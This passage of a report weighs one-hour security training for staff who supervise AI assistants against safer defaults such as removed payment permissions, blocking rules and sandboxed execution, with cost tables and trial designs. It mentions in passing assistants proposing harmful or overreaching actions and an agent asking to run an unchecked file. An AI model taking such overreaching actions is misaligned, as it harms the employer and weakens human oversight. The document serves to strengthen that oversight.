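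Several small firms could use the same designs and scoring rules and combine their results. Detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations takes about 120 people per group, or about 60 with a good baseline. Three firms with 40 developers each would have enough people for two groups of 60. Each firm should randomly assign its own staff so that differences between firms aren't mistaken for effects of training. Firms should also expect to lose participants. Of the 75 developers who registered for Mousavi and colleagues' study, 44 remained in the final analysis.

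### Comparing an hour of training with safer defaults

A course can improve behaviour and still be a poor use of money. A fair evaluation compares it with what the employer could achieve by spending the same budget on safer defaults, such as removing an assistant's access to payments or having ordinary code check each request. Merritt and colleagues remind organisers to count staff time, which is often the largest cost of training.

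Suppose a company has 200 employees who supervise AI assistants. A one-hour course for all of them would cost £10,000, of which £9,000 is for their time and £1,000 is for preparation. The same money would pay for 125 hours of engineering work. The assistants propose 50 harmful actions a year, and employees approve 40% of them. Each approved action costs £2,000, so the company loses £40,000 a year.

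| | Training | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed effect | Approvals of harmful actions fall from 40% to 35% | Code blocks 30 of the 50 actions; people still approve 40% of the rest |
| Harmful actions prevented | 2.5 | 12 |
| Losses avoided in a year | £5,000 | £24,000 |
| Disruption and maintenance | None assumed | £4,000 |
| Benefit before the initial £10,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 |

These figures are invented, and an employer should replace them with its own. The most useful result is the break-even point, where training halves approvals from 40% to 20% and so matches the safer default. An employer whose trial doesn't suggest an effect that large should pay for the default first. The effect of training might also fade within months, while the default lasts as long as someone maintains it.

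Safer defaults can also block necessary actions. In Yan's study, rules set to "never" blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 that the task required. Designs that tie each approval to a specific effect may be less disruptive. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested such designs on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents. The agent completed all 97 without a wrongful block and asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average. The approvers were simulated, so real staff might have refused more.

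A default setting can also protect people from requests they couldn't judge even after training. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an agent that asks to run "setup.py", a file that could contain any code. Most office workers couldn't check the file, but running it in an isolated environment by default would protect them all.

A large employer can test the course and the safer default in one trial. It randomly picks half its teams to take the course, then makes a separate random draw to pick the half that get the default. Some teams will then have both and some neither. Everyone's results count in both comparisons, but testing whether the course works better alongside the default would take many more people.

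Evaluations of security training need to measure how many harmful actions go ahead per person, not the share of requests people approve. A good default setting stops many bad requests before anyone sees them, and the remaining ones may be harder to judge, so the approval rate could rise even as the number of harmful actions falls.

Training developers overlaps with providing safer defaults, because developers design the defaults. If an hour's lesson leads a developer to remove the payment permission from an assistant used by 200 people, all 200 benefit without taking a course. A cost comparison should count that change as a benefit of the lesson only if trained developers remove such permissions more often than the control group does.
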